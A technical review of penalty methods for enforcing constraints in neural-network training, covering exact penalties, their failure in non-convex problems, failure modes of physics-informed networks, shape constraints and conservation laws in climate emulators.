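The plain violation, max(0, *g*), has a corner at the limit, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. It is usually called the absolute-value penalty, because its counterpart for a constraint that a quantity must equal zero is the absolute value of that quantity. Machine-learning papers also call it a hinge penalty. In the small problem, the total has a slope of −2 + *m* just above *x* = 1. Once *m* is at least 2, moving past the limit no longer lowers the total, and the minimum is exactly at the corner. Optimisation theorists call such a penalty exact, meaning that a finite weight gives the true constrained solution.

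Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Matching*, prove a version for many constraints at once. They fine-tune language models and want each model to keep certain preferences between possible next words, so they add a penalty whenever training weakens one of those preferences too far. Their theorem is general, however. Let *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on be the constraints, let *m*ₐ be the weight on the violation of constraint *a*, and let *J* be the penalised total:

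*J*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) + sum of *m*ₐ × max(0, *g*ₐ(*x*))

The theorem assumes that there is a permitted point *x*\* and a finite multiplier λₐ ≥ 0 for each constraint, equal to zero unless *x*\* is exactly at that limit, such that for every *x*, permitted or not,

*f*(*x*) + sum of λₐ × *g*ₐ(*x*) ≥ *f*(*x*\*)

This is the global lower-bound condition. If every weight *m*ₐ is larger than its multiplier λₐ, the global minimisers of *J* are exactly the global solutions of the constrained problem. The proof has five steps:

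1. For each constraint, *m*ₐ × max(0, *g*ₐ) is at least λₐ*g*ₐ + (*m*ₐ − λₐ) × max(0, *g*ₐ). If *g*ₐ is positive, the two sides are equal. Otherwise the left side is zero and the right side is λₐ*g*ₐ, which is zero or negative.
2. Adding these inequalities together with *f* shows that *J*(*x*) is at least *f*(*x*) + sum of λₐ*g*ₐ(*x*) + sum of (*m*ₐ − λₐ) × max(0, *g*ₐ(*x*)).
3. By the global lower-bound condition, the first two parts of that expression are at least *f*(*x*\*). So *J*(*x*) is at least *f*(*x*\*) plus the sum of (*m*ₐ − λₐ) × max(0, *g*ₐ(*x*)).
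4. At *x*\* there are no violations, so *J*(*x*\*) = *f*(*x*\*). At any point with a violation, the extra sum in step 3 is positive because *m*ₐ exceeds λₐ, so *J* is higher than at *x*\*. No such point can minimise *J*.
5. At permitted points *J* equals *f*, and step 3 shows that neither can be below *f*(*x*\*). The lowest value of *J* is therefore also the lowest permitted value of *f*, and the same points reach it.

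In the small problem, *x*\* is 1 and λ is 2. The condition holds because (*x* − 2)² + 2(*x* − 1) equals (*x* − 1)² + 1, which is never below 1. The theorem requires a weight strictly above the multiplier, although here a weight of exactly 2 also works. A weight of 2 would not work if the objective were −2*x*, because every *x* ≥ 1 would then have the same total.

Every constraint needs a large enough weight of its own. If a designer averages the violations of 23 hourly limits, each limit gets only 1/23 of the overall weight. A limit with a multiplier of 2 therefore needs an overall weight above 46, even if every other limit needs much less.

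Some constraints have no finite multiplier. Suppose the designer writes the requirement *x* = 1 as (*x* − 1)² ≤ 0. The permitted point is the same, but the plain violation is now itself a square, so any finite weight *m* leaves the same error of 1/(1 + *m*) as before. Seow (2026), in *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, penalises plain violations without assuming that multipliers exist, and so proves only that the best penalised value approaches the best constrained value as the weights go to infinity.

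### Where non-convexity breaks the proof

The proof uses the shape of the objective only in step 3. If *f* and the constraints are convex and some point lies strictly inside every limit, suitable multipliers always exist. *Hinge-Proximal Stochastic Gradient Methods for Convex Optimization with Functional Constraints* (2025) relies on the consequence that, with a large enough weight, any solution of the penalised problem also solves the constrained one. In a non-convex problem, the multiplier describes only the objective's slope near *x*\*, and the objective may be much lower far outside the limit.

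Suppose the objective follows (*x* − 2)² up to *x* = 3.25 and (*x* − 10)² − 44 beyond that, while the limit is still 1. The curve has no break, but it now has a second, deeper valley at *x* = 10. Near the limit nothing has changed, so the multiplier is still 2. The condition fails, since at *x* = 10 the left side is −44 + 18 = −26, far below 1. The outcome now depends on the weight and on where gradient descent starts:

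| Weight on the violation | Global minimum of the total | Where descent from *x* = 10 stops |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 14 | 1 | 1 |

With a weight of 4, twice the multiplier, the best penalised solution still breaks the limit by 7. The penalty is exact only for weights above 6. In general, the weight must exceed the greatest reduction in the objective per unit of violation, which is the largest value of (*f*(*x*\*) − *f*(*x*)) divided by the violation at *x*, over all forbidden points *x*. Computing this requires knowing the objective far from the solution.

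The two-valley example also shows that the global lower-bound condition is sufficient but not necessary, because no multiplier satisfies it and the penalty is still exact for weights above 6. Penalising the violation can therefore reach solutions that no weight on the quantity itself can reach, as in the cosine example. The same is true of the three language model versions described earlier, where no weight on word count selected the 150-word version. If the designer penalises only words beyond the 160-word limit, the 200-word version is penalised for 40 words, and any weight above 0.15 per excess word makes the 150-word version the best.

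At a weight of 10, the global minimum satisfies the limit, but gradient descent can still stop at *x* = 5. In *Single-loop Algorithms for Stochastic Non-Convex Optimization with Weakly-Convex Constraints*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) call finding a global optimum of a non-convex problem intractable and prove a weaker result about where descent can stop. They assume that the objective's slope is never steeper than some number *L* and that, wherever a constraint is broken, the average violation has a slope of at least δ. If the weight is larger than *L*/δ (plus a small allowance for incomplete training), the penalty's slope is steeper than the objective's at every point that breaks a constraint, so descent cannot settle there. In the two-valley example, the objective's steepest slope between 1 and 10 is 13.5 and the violation's slope is 1, so the same reasoning gives a threshold of 13.5,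 which is why a weight of 14 succeeds in the table.

Their theorem guarantees a point that nearly meets the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. Such a point satisfies the constraints to within a small tolerance, but better permitted points may exist elsewhere. The assumption about δ is also hard to verify for a neural network, where all the constraints share the same parameters. Wang and colleagues point out that the corrections for different violated constraints can cancel out. The penalty can then have almost no slope even though several constraints are violated.

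### The cost of a large weight

If a designer chooses an enormous weight because the threshold is unknown, training becomes slower and less stable. Suppose the small problem has a second parameter, *y*, with its own term (*y* − 3)² and no constraint. With a squared penalty of weight *m*, the total curves 1 + *m* times as sharply in the *x* direction as in the *y* direction, a ratio called the condition number. Gradient descent uses the same step size for both parameters, and the sharper direction limits how large that step can be.

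Without the penalty, a single step would solve for both parameters. At *m* = 99, a safe step is 0.005 times the slope, so each step removes only 1% of the remaining error in *y*. Reducing that error tenfold takes about 230 steps. At *m* = 999, it takes about 2,300. Making the violation ten times smaller therefore takes ten times as many steps, most of them spent on *y*, which the constraint doesn't involve.

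Ye shows that the same thing happens in general: increasing the weight multiplies the curvature in the directions that affect the constraints and leaves the other directions unchanged. Lanzillotta and colleagues derive an upper bound on the number of training steps, and this bound also grows with the weight. They suggest raising the weight slowly and starting each stage from the previous solution, so that each stage needs little further optimization. *PENEX* (2025) reports that large weights on a squared penalty made the loss poorly conditioned in network training, and adopts a compromise.

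The plain violation needs only a finite weight, but too large a weight makes the model overshoot at the corner. With a step size of 0.01 and a weight of 3, a model at *x* = 1.01 moves back to 0.9998. With a weight of 100, the same step size sends it back to 0.03, and it takes 34 more steps to cross the limit again, which triggers another jump. Smaller steps reduce the jumps but slow the rest of training. *Multi periods mean-DCVaR optimization* (2026), which trains a network to choose investments under a limit on risk, penalizes both the plain violation, for exactness, and the squared violation, for numerical stability.

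### Conditions a practitioner would need

A penalty can guarantee a constraint before training starts only if a solution that meets the constraint exists, the penalty measures the violation everywhere that matters, the weight is large enough, and the optimiser reaches a global minimum. Nguyen and Donti (2025), in *FSNet*, study networks that solve engineering problems such as running a power grid. They note that penalty methods have no such guarantee and can produce answers that badly break the constraints. They attribute such failures to optimisation error, representation error (the network cannot express the right function) and generalisation error.

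We can sometimes tell in advance whether a permitted solution exists. Seow's network prices catastrophe bonds, which lose value when disasters become more frequent, so the constraint is that the predicted price must never rise with the disaster rate. The network is built from adjustable one-variable functions, and it meets the constraint if all the functions along the relevant paths slope the right way, so permitted networks exist. In Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning, the starting model is a permitted solution because it already has all the preferences it is supposed to keep. In other problems, training a model that meets the limit proves that a permitted solution exists, but failing to find one doesn't prove that there is none. If no permitted solution exists, raising the weight only leads to a compromise among violations. Ye shows that the squared-penalty method can then settle at a point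 where the violation merely stops falling.

Measuring the violation everywhere is possible in theory. Seow averages it over a distribution that gives some probability to every region of inputs. Because the slope is continuous, a price that rises with the disaster rate at one point also rises in a small neighbourhood, which makes the average positive. In practice, training estimates this average from a finite sample, which can miss violations between the sampled points. A designer with one or two input variables can check a much finer grid, but this provides strong evidence rather than proof. A fine grid is impractical for a model with thousands of inputs, and compliance with a constraint on future data can only be estimated from samples.

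No general test shows in advance that the weight is large enough, because the threshold depends on the whole objective. If a violation remains after training, the weight may be too small, or training may have stopped early or got stuck. Raising the weight and continuing to train can help distinguish these causes, but it slows training. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) tried weights from 0.1 to 100 on a model of a distillation process and found it difficult to choose one that gave both a good fit and small violations.

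The hardest requirement to check is that training has reached a global minimum. If no term in the loss can be negative, a total loss of zero proves it, but noisy data usually make zero loss impossible. Training may leave violations even on a tiny problem. In *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026) trained a small network 100 times to fit a rising curve to 100 noisy observations. They penalised any downward slope at 200 points in proportion to its size, with a weight that could increase during training. Only 2 of the 100 networks had no violations when checked at 10,000 points.

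The violations were very small. On average, the curve sloped downwards at 0.6% of the checked points, compared with 24% without the penalty, and the steepest downward slope averaged 0.0003 instead of 1.2. This would be good enough for most forecasts, but Wiedemann and colleagues are concerned with stricter uses, such as pricing models in which even a slight violation can let traders make a riskless profit. They attribute the failures to drift. Once the network meets the constraint at a point, the penalty there has zero gradient, and later updates can make the network violate the constraint again. A network whose structure allows only rising curves had no violations in any of 100 runs, and its average error was also slightly lower, at 0.085 against 0.092.

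Wang and colleagues prove a weaker bound that does not require training to reach a global minimum. It applies if the starting model meets every constraint and the trained model's total loss is no higher than the starting model's. The weighted sum of the violations is then at most the fall in the main loss divided by the penalty weight. For example, if the main loss starts at 2 and cannot go below zero, a penalty weight of 100 keeps that sum at or below 0.02. A designer can check both conditions on the training data. However, the bound limits only the sum, so a single constraint could account for all of the violation.

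After training, the designer can also measure violations directly. If the designer checks every case that matters and finds no violations, the constraint holds, regardless of the weight or where the optimiser stopped. The weight and the global minimum matter for predicting this result beforehand, and for knowing whether the model is also the best one that meets the constraint.

### Targets outside the objective

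An exact penalty gives the lowest value of *f* among the permitted models. The theorem guarantees nothing about the primary target if neither *f* nor the constraints include it. Wang and colleagues note that, under their method, a model can keep every required preference and still put more probability on a wrong answer if the starting model already preferred that answer.

Lanzillotta and colleagues measured such a gap in a second experiment, where networks hid a 200-bit message in chest X-rays. The loss rewarded recovering the message and making the altered image hard to tell from an original. The constraint set a minimum image quality, measured in decibels from the average squared change to the pixels. Neither the loss nor the constraint included diagnosis. With the minimum at 30 decibels, training brought the images above the limit, but a separate classifier's scores for detecting the dataset's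 14 conditions all fell, by 0.001 to 0.023 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At 40 decibels, no score fell by more than 0.002, although the network made more errors in recovering the message. The penalty enforced both limits, and only the test with the classifier showed that 30 decibels was too low for diagnosis.

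## Small physics residuals with wrong solutions

If a physics-informed network had a residual of zero everywhere and met its initial and boundary conditions exactly, its output would solve the equation. But training computes the residual at a limited number of points and rarely brings it to zero, so a network can finish training with a small loss and an output very different from the solution.

### A wave that fades away

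The standard example is the convection equation, which describes something carried along at a constant speed, such as dye in a steady stream:

rate of change in time + speed × slope in space = 0

Researchers usually test it on positions from 0 to 2π joined into a ring, so that whatever leaves one end re-enters at the other. The starting shape is sin *x*, and time runs from 0 to 1. The exact solution, sin(*x* − speed × *t*), is the same wave shifted along the ring. At a speed of 50, the wave goes round almost eight times.

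PINNs learn this easily at low speeds. At a speed of 50, a standard network outputs zero over most of the domain (Andersen and Matsubara, 2026, *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*). *FP64 is All You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average training loss of 0.0133 and an average relative error of 76% for such networks. The relative error is the root mean square error divided by the root mean square of the true solution, so a network that outputs zero everywhere has a relative error of 100%.

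Zero is a trivial solution that satisfies the equation whatever the starting shape. It also satisfies the ring condition, because it is zero at both ends. It violates only the starting condition at *t* = 0, where its mean squared error is 0.5. If every term in the loss has a weight of 1, a network can get a total loss below 0.5 by reproducing the starting wave and then letting it fade.

The equation does not allow the wave to fade, so fading should produce a large residual. Suppose the wave keeps moving at the right speed while its height *a*(*t*) falls from 1 to 0. The residual is then *a*′(*t*) × sin(*x* − 50*t*), and its mean square over the whole domain is half the mean of *a*′². This is 0.5 for a steady fade over the full time and 5 for a fade over a tenth of the time. A network with a loss of 0.0133 must somehow be avoiding such a large residual.

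The network could fade the wave between collocation points. On a grid of 20 time points by 20 positions, neighbouring times are 1/19 apart. If the wave fades entirely within one such gap, the residual is zero at every grid point, although the mean squared residual over the whole domain is at least 9.5.

The network could also learn a solution in which the wave shrinks slightly each time it crosses the seam of the ring, because the condition that the two ends match is only a penalty. If the wave loses about an eighth of its original height per crossing, almost nothing is left at the end. This solution satisfies the equation exactly between the two ends and matches the initial condition, so its loss comes only from the mismatch at the seam, which has a mean square of about 0.007. The solution has a relative error of 53%, and its loss would be just as small if training checked every point in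 the domain.

If the wave fades out at the seam by *t* = 0.55 instead, the loss is 0.013 and the relative error is 76%, almost exactly the averages Xu and colleagues measured. This example shows that a small loss can accompany a large error even without gaps between the collocation points, though the match does not prove that their networks failed in this way. A larger weight on the seam condition would increase the loss from this fade.

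### When a small residual means a small error

An equation is stable if the error is at most some constant times the residual, so that a small residual guarantees a small error. The constant depends on the norm used to measure the size of the error and residual, commonly the root mean square or the largest absolute value.

The convection equation is stable in the mean-square norm. At a point moving with the wave, the error changes at a rate equal to the residual, so the error at time *t* is the total residual accumulated along the way. When the solution is exactly right at the start and the seam, the mean squared error is therefore at most half the mean squared residual. Errors at the seam are more harmful because each of the wave's eight or so crossings adds a new one. Doubling the speed doubles the number of crossings, so the same small mismatch produces a larger error.

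Some equations give no such guarantee. Doumèche, Biau and Boyer (2023), in *On the convergence of PINNs*, use the equation *x* × *u*′(*x*) = 0 for *x* between −1 and 1, with the condition *u*(1) = 1. The only smooth solution is *u* = 1 everywhere. A function such as tanh(*px*), which climbs from −1 to 1 in a steep step at the centre, meets the condition almost exactly. Its slope is large only where *x* is close to zero, so the product stays small:

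| Steepness *p* | Mean squared residual | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.00002 | 2.0 |

These residuals are averages over the whole interval, so neither more collocation points nor a better optimiser would help. The loss approaches zero while the left half of the solution stays at −1. But the largest residual stays at about 0.45 no matter how steep the step is, so a designer who checked the maximum as well as the average would notice the step.

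Doumèche and colleagues trace the problem to a lack of coercivity. A loss is coercive if it is at least some positive constant times the squared size of the function, counting its derivatives. A coercive loss would therefore keep growing as a step in the function got steeper. They point out that most equations people solve with PINNs are not coercive.

### A ridge in the loss landscape

Researchers initially attributed these failures to the difficulty of training. In *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021) found that PINNs failed on even slightly complex convection, reaction and diffusion problems. They showed that the networks could represent the right solutions, and concluded that the physics terms made the loss very hard to optimise. In their account, the optimiser got stuck in a local minimum with a high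 loss.

That description does not fit later experiments, which found failed networks with losses close to zero. Researchers then pictured the failed network in a low valley, separated by a ridge from the valley of the true solution. Gradient descent moves downhill, so it could not cross the ridge.

In *Sub-Sequential Physics-Informed Learning with State Space Model*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) still assumed such a ridge. They argued that neural networks favour simple functions and that the zero function has almost the same loss as the true solution. They also proved that, for any finite set of points, infinitely many functions satisfy an equation at those points and almost nowhere else. Later that year, several of them rejected the assumption of a ridge in *FP64 is All You Need*.

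### Too few digits

Xu and colleagues tested for the ridge by taking a fully trained network that had failed on the convection equation and continuing its training with 64-bit numbers, which carry about sixteen significant digits, instead of the 32-bit numbers most neural networks use, which carry about seven. Over another 2,000 iterations, the loss fell a little further and the error fell steeply. If a ridge had surrounded the failed network, the loss would have had to rise along the way. It did not, which rules out a ridge around that network, though not around every failed network.

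They also trained 32-bit networks from 2,000 random starting points, and all of them failed. They argue that if there were two separate valleys, at least a few networks should have started in the right one. This argument is weaker, because the right valley could be so small that all 2,000 starting points missed it. But the result does rule out an unlucky start as the explanation.

They attribute this to the optimiser stopping too early. They used L-BFGS, a popular optimiser for PINNs that estimates the curvature of the loss from its recent steps. The standard software ends a round of L-BFGS steps when the changes fall below 0.0000001. Just above 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000012 apart, so rounding can erase a smaller change and make training look finished. Successful runs also passed through a stage with a low loss and a large error, so a run that stops there looks as if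 it has converged.

Xu and colleagues compared both precisions on four standard problems with 10,201 collocation points, arranged in a grid of 101 by 101. The reaction equation describes growth that levels off, the wave equation describes a vibrating string, and the Allen–Cahn equation describes a mixture separating into two phases. The second column, calculated here with a weight of 1 on every term, gives the loss of a network that outputs zero everywhere:

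| Equation | Loss of zero output | 32-bit loss | 32-bit relative error | 64-bit loss | 64-bit relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convection | 0.50 | 0.013 | 76% | 0.000005 | 0.7% |
| Reaction | 0.22 | 0.199 | 98% | 0.00001 | 5.0% |
| Wave | 0.63 | 0.017 | 28% | 0.00004 | 0.8% |
| Allen–Cahn | 0.14 | 0.470 | 97% | 0.00001 | 5.5% |

Only the convection and wave equations combine a small loss with a wrong solution. On the reaction equation, the 32-bit loss is close to that of outputting zero everywhere, and on the Allen–Cahn equation it is more than three times as high. In those two cases, the failure is visible in the loss.

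In all four problems, the better solution has a much lower training loss, so the 32-bit failures are optimisation failures by Ng's test, described earlier. Overfitting cannot fully explain them, because a network that had only fitted the collocation points would have a training loss near zero, as the 64-bit networks do.

Precision affected plain networks and also two architectures designed to prevent these failures. Both architectures began to fail again when the researchers reduced the precision slightly. Every architecture tested on the convection equation succeeded in 64-bit arithmetic.

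*FP64 is All You Need* also plots the loss around trained networks and finds a single connected trough instead of many separate basins. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, likewise found landscapes that looked smooth and convex near the solution. They studied a one-dimensional boundary value problem and the stretching of a rubber-like material, and they built the boundary conditions into the network. That removes any difficulty caused by boundary penalties, so their result provides little evidence about a wave that fades at a seam.

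### Good residuals only at the collocation points

Leiteritz and Pflüger described a different cause in 2021, using the earlier example of a weight on a spring. With 68 randomly placed collocation points, their network reproduced the oscillation. With 32, it usually followed the oscillation for a while, then switched to zero and stayed there. The switch happened where the random placement had left a wide gap between two neighbouring points.

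The residual of the spring equation is the outside force that would be needed to produce the network's motion. The weight has a mass of 1.5 and passes through the centre at a speed of 2, so stopping it there within 0.2 time units requires an average force of 15. If no collocation point falls within that interval, this force adds nothing to the physics loss. The weight then stays at rest at the centre, which satisfies the equation at every later collocation point.

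Leiteritz and Pflüger saw a spike in the residual at the moment of failure and added a penalty on how steeply the residual changes. With this penalty, 32 random points were enough, or 12 evenly spaced ones. In a larger comparison, they trained 30 networks for each number of points. At about 20 points, almost all the networks with evenly spaced points succeeded, while most of those with random points failed.

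Andersen and Matsubara argue that the same thing happens in the well-known failures. They trained a network on the convection equation at a speed of 50, using a grid of 400 points inside the domain and 200 for each condition, and measured the loss on a test set with 10,000 random points in the domain. The training loss fell while the test loss stayed high. When they plotted the residual against time, it was large in some regions but dipped sharply at the collocation points.

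Those dips are direct evidence of overfitting, because nothing in the equation makes the grid times special. The further claim that the network had reached a near-global minimum is less convincing, because the training loss levelled off at about 0.1, while the exact solution has a loss of zero on any set of points. The network therefore overfitted and was also not fully optimised.

They also found that more precise arithmetic is not enough to guarantee the right solution. They had solved the wave equation correctly in 64-bit arithmetic on 10,201 points, but the same test failed on 144 points, again with dips at the collocation points. Adding a penalty that flattens the residual around each point gave the right solution on the same 144 points. 64-bit arithmetic is not strictly necessary either, because the convection network succeeded in 32-bit arithmetic on its 400-point grid when they penalised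 the sum of its squared parameters.

Andersen and Matsubara tried three penalties on the convection equation in 32-bit arithmetic:

- The penalty on the slope of each residual, which extends an older method called double backpropagation, succeeded after a little over 5,000 iterations.
- The penalty on squared parameters, known as L2 or ridge regularisation, also succeeded but took longer and left a higher test loss.
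- The penalty on the absolute values of the parameters, known as L1 regularisation, stopped the overfitting but left a large error, because the network was hard to optimise.

The L1 result shows that removing overfitting is not always enough. Success with a penalty does not prove that overfitting was the only problem, because the added term also changes the loss landscape. Comparing training and test residuals does not have this weakness.

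The slope penalty combined with 64-bit arithmetic gave the most accurate results on all four standard problems. The relative error on the convection equation was 0.0005%, compared with 0.7% for 64-bit arithmetic alone, with 800 collocation points in total instead of 10,403. The reduction in points somewhat overstates the saving, because each point now supplies the slopes of the residual as well as its value. Andersen and Matsubara estimate that the extra derivatives double the theoretical amount of computation per iteration, though the network needs fewer iterations.

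They attribute a 32-bit network's failure on the Allen–Cahn equation to stiff optimisation rather than overfitting. Its training and test losses stayed close together, and both stopped falling too soon. In a stiff problem, the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others, as it is with a very large penalty weight. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic fixed the failure without any regularisation. Late in the 64-bit run the test loss began to rise, so the network had started to overfit after learning the solution.

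Much of the disagreement comes from using "failure mode" for different problems. Xu and colleagues used a dense grid, on which the failed networks' training loss could still be reduced considerably. Andersen and Matsubara used sparse grids, on which a network could satisfy the equation at the training points and violate it everywhere else. Measuring the residual at new points distinguishes these problems. If the residual is much higher there than at the training points, the network has overfitted. If it is equally high at both, optimisation has stopped too early. If it is low at both and the solution is still wrong, the designer should check the boundary terms and the stability of the equation.

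### How far overfitting can go

Doumèche and colleagues prove that overfitting in PINNs can be unlimited. They compare the training loss, which averages the residual over the collocation points, with the full loss, which averages it over the whole domain. For two problems, they construct sequences of networks whose training loss goes to zero while their full loss goes to infinity.

The first problem is an object slowed by friction, with noisy measurements of its position. The equation is mass × acceleration + friction × velocity = 0. The overfitted network's output is a staircase that passes through every measurement, with flat steps at the collocation points and jumps between them. On a flat step the velocity and acceleration are both zero, so the residual is zero. A jump of height *h* in a time *d* has a velocity of about *h*/*d*, and the squared velocity averaged over the whole time grows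 like 1/*d* as *d* shrinks.

With noisy measurements, this staircase has a lower training loss than the true motion. The true motion satisfies the equation but does not exactly match the measurements, while the staircase fits both exactly at the points that training checks. By Ng's test, the objective is at fault, and a perfect optimiser would return the staircase rather than the true motion. The second problem concerns the temperature of a wire whose ends stay at zero. It has no measurements, so the true solution also has zero training loss, and the wrong function can only equal it. The overfitted network gives the right temperatures at the start and zero immediately afterwards.

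The construction works for any number of collocation points in any arrangement and needs only a small network, with four units per layer being enough for the wire. It extends to every equation that holds wherever a function is locally constant, including the convection, wave, Maxwell and Navier–Stokes equations. The theorem shows that such networks exist, but not that gradient descent finds them. Their parameters must grow without limit, so training would have to move far from a typical starting point to reach them.

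One remedy is a ridge penalty, which discourages the growth of the parameters. Doumèche and colleagues prove that the size of the parameters limits how steep the network's output and its derivatives can be, so a staircase with nearly vertical jumps has a large ridge penalty. They also prove that if the weight on this penalty shrinks slowly enough as the number of points grows, the full loss of the trained network approaches the lowest value that any network of that size can reach. As the network widens, that value approaches the lowest value that any smooth function can reach. The theorem covers many linear and nonlinear equations and assumes that training minimises the regularised loss.

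The weight on the ridge penalty in the theorem shrinks very slowly as points are added. Let *n* be the number of collocation points or of boundary points, whichever is smaller. For the Navier–Stokes equations and a network with two hidden layers, the weight is *n* to the power −1/116. It is still 0.89 with a million points, and reaches 0.5 only when *n* is about 8 × 10³⁴. A ridge penalty that strong would pull most networks towards very smooth functions. Doumèche and colleagues acknowledge that their choice may be larger than necessary, because it has to work for a broad class of equations. For practical use, they suggest estimating the gap between the training loss and the full loss with new points, and using the smallest weight that keeps the gap under control.

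A ridge penalty makes the full loss small, but a wrong solution can still have a small full loss, as with the equation *x* × *u*′(*x*) = 0. For linear equations, Doumèche and colleagues add a Sobolev penalty, which is the mean square of the output and its derivatives up to a chosen order. The step tanh(*px*) with *p* = 100 has a mean squared slope of about 67, so a Sobolev weight of 0.001 adds 0.067 to its loss for the slope alone, and far more for the curvature. The correct solution, *u* = 1, has no slope, so the penalty adds only 0.001, from the mean square of the output.

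With this Sobolev penalty, the full loss has exactly one minimiser, and the trained networks approach it as first the number of points and then the network width go to infinity. If the penalty's weight is then reduced towards zero, the minimiser and its derivatives converge to those of the true solution, provided that the equation has a unique, sufficiently smooth solution. The order of these limits matters because removing the penalty too early would bring back the steep step.

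The ridge penalty is still necessary because training measures the Sobolev penalty at collocation points too. A staircase that is flat at those points has no measured slope. The ridge penalty applies to the network's parameters, so it does not depend on where the output is sampled.

### A rising curve that falls between grid points

The same problem occurs without a differential equation. In the experiment by Wiedemann and colleagues described in the previous section, a network had to fit a curve that never slopes downwards, and training penalised downward slopes at 200 fixed points. They repeated the experiment with a network built from sine functions, which can oscillate much faster than an ordinary small network. In the run they show, the penalty fell almost to zero, yet the curve still sloped downwards between the points. These are the averages over ten runs, checked at 10,000 points:

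| Method | Mean error on the data | Points with a downward slope | Steepest downward slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.000001 | 37% | 43 |
| Penalty on violations | 0.068 | 1.6% | 0.38 |
| Slack variable | 0.071 | 0 | 0 |
| Only rising curves possible | 0.081 | 0 | 0 |

The steepest downward slope under the penalty averaged 0.0003 with the ordinary network, so the faster network's worst violations were more than a thousand times larger. The grid points were about 0.01 apart in both cases. The grid density needed therefore depends on how quickly the network's output can change between points.

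A slack variable is a classical way to turn an inequality into an equation. Instead of requiring a slope to be at least zero, one requires it to equal another quantity that cannot be negative. Wiedemann and colleagues represent that quantity with a second network whose output is always positive. Training penalises the difference between the first network's slope and the second network's output, while both networks adjust to fit the data.

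The difference between the two networks rarely reaches zero, so, unlike an ordinary penalty, it continues to affect the slope at points where the constraint already holds. The second network also tends to produce smooth functions, so matching it makes the slope less likely to dip between grid points. In each of the ten runs, the slope was positive at all 10,000 points.

Wiedemann and colleagues acknowledge that these checks do not prove that the curve rises everywhere. The method also needs a second network of a suitable size. When they used an ordinary second network with 256 units per layer, its output collapsed to zero and the first network became almost flat. A flat curve satisfies the constraint trivially but ignores the data.

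Dense sampling also becomes harder as the number of inputs grows. In another experiment, the networks had to learn convex functions of two to five variables. Each training step drew 10,000 new points, so the networks could not memorise a fixed grid, and the final check used ten million. With two variables, the slack method had no violations in any of its five runs, while the ordinary penalty left some in every run. With three, the slack method left violations in some runs. With four or five, every network had violations under both methods, but the worst violations were three to five times larger under the ordinary penalty.

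## Physics penalties in weather and climate models

Some of the failures in the previous section happened because training checked the physics at too few points. Conservation laws largely avoid this problem because they concern totals, which a computer can check on every training example by adding up a few numbers. For example, water that evaporates into a column of air must either stay there or fall as rain, apart from what the wind carries in or out. Weather and climate researchers also have plenty of data, so the effect of a physics penalty on their models' forecasts is fairly easy to isolate.

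### Four laws for a cloud emulator

Climate models divide the atmosphere into grid cells tens of kilometres wide, which are too coarse to represent most clouds. They need a separate formula for how rising air and clouds move heat and water up and down within each cell. In *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*, Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to predict this transport. The data came from a simulation of an ocean-covered planet, with a small cloud-resolving model running inside every grid cell. They used 42 million samples from one simulated year for training and 42 million from the next for validation.

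The network receives 304 numbers that describe a column of air, such as the temperature and humidity at 30 levels. It returns 218 numbers, including the heating and moistening at each level, the rain, and the radiation at the top and bottom of the column. Four conservation laws relate these numbers, one each for energy, water, longwave (heat) radiation and shortwave (solar) radiation. The shortwave law, for example, requires the total sunlight absorbed at the 30 levels to equal the sunlight entering at the top minus the sunlight leaving at the bottom.

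Small violations of energy conservation matter in a climate model because the extra carbon dioxide in a climate projection changes the energy balance by about 1 watt per square metre. An emulator that creates or destroys that much energy can mask the effect under study.

The penalty is the mean squared violation of the four laws. The loss gives it a share α and gives the squared error the remaining 1 − α, so α = 0.5 corresponds to a penalty weight of 1 and α = 0.99 to a weight of 99. These are the results on the validation data, where both quantities are in squared watts per square metre:

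| Network | α | Squared error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | – | 290 | 28 |
| Unconstrained, best of many | 0 | 149 | 91 |
| Unconstrained, from the sweep | 0 | 150 | 460 |
| Soft constraint | 0.01 | 151 | 38 |
| Soft constraint | 0.25 | 160 | 59 |
| Soft constraint | 0.5 | 180 | 4.9 |
| Soft constraint | 0.75 | 210 | 4.4 |
| Soft constraint | 0.99 | 390 | 3.0 |
| Laws built into the network | – | 152 | below 0.000000001 |

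The unconstrained networks have about half the error of linear regression but break the laws more. At α = 0.99 the order is reversed, and the network nearly obeys the laws but is a worse emulator than linear regression. *Towards Physically-Consistent, Data-Driven Models of Convection* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2020) reports that a network trained at α = 1 also did worse than linear regression. This is not surprising, since at α = 1 the loss no longer measures fit to the data. A network could satisfy the water law in any weather by predicting that rainfall equals evaporation and that humidity stays the same at every level.

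Even the strictest soft constraint in the table doesn't reach the accuracy that climate work needs. A penalty of 3.0 means a typical violation of about 1.7 watts per square metre, which is more than the carbon dioxide signal. Some of these violations would cancel over a long simulation, but nothing in the loss ensures this.

### Much of the trade-off came from training

Beucler and colleagues' results suggest that most of the rise in error did not come from the trade-off they describe between performance and physical constraints. Their network with the laws built in has a penalty of practically zero and an error of 152, so meeting the constraints does not require an error above 152. With the soft constraint, the error reached 390 and the penalty still did not fall below 3.

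Ng's test, which compares the objective's value for two solutions, supports the same conclusion. At α = 0.99, the network trained for that loss scores 0.99 × 3.0 + 0.01 × 390, or about 6.9. On the same loss, the network trained at α = 0.75 scores about 6.5, and the one with built-in laws scores 1.5. An ordinary network should be able to come close to 1.5, because the built-in laws only add and subtract its inputs and outputs. So the better emulators had lower loss, but training failed to find them. A likely reason is that a large penalty weight makes the optimisation stiff. Beucler and colleagues had to choose their optimiser for its stability on the soft-constrained networks.

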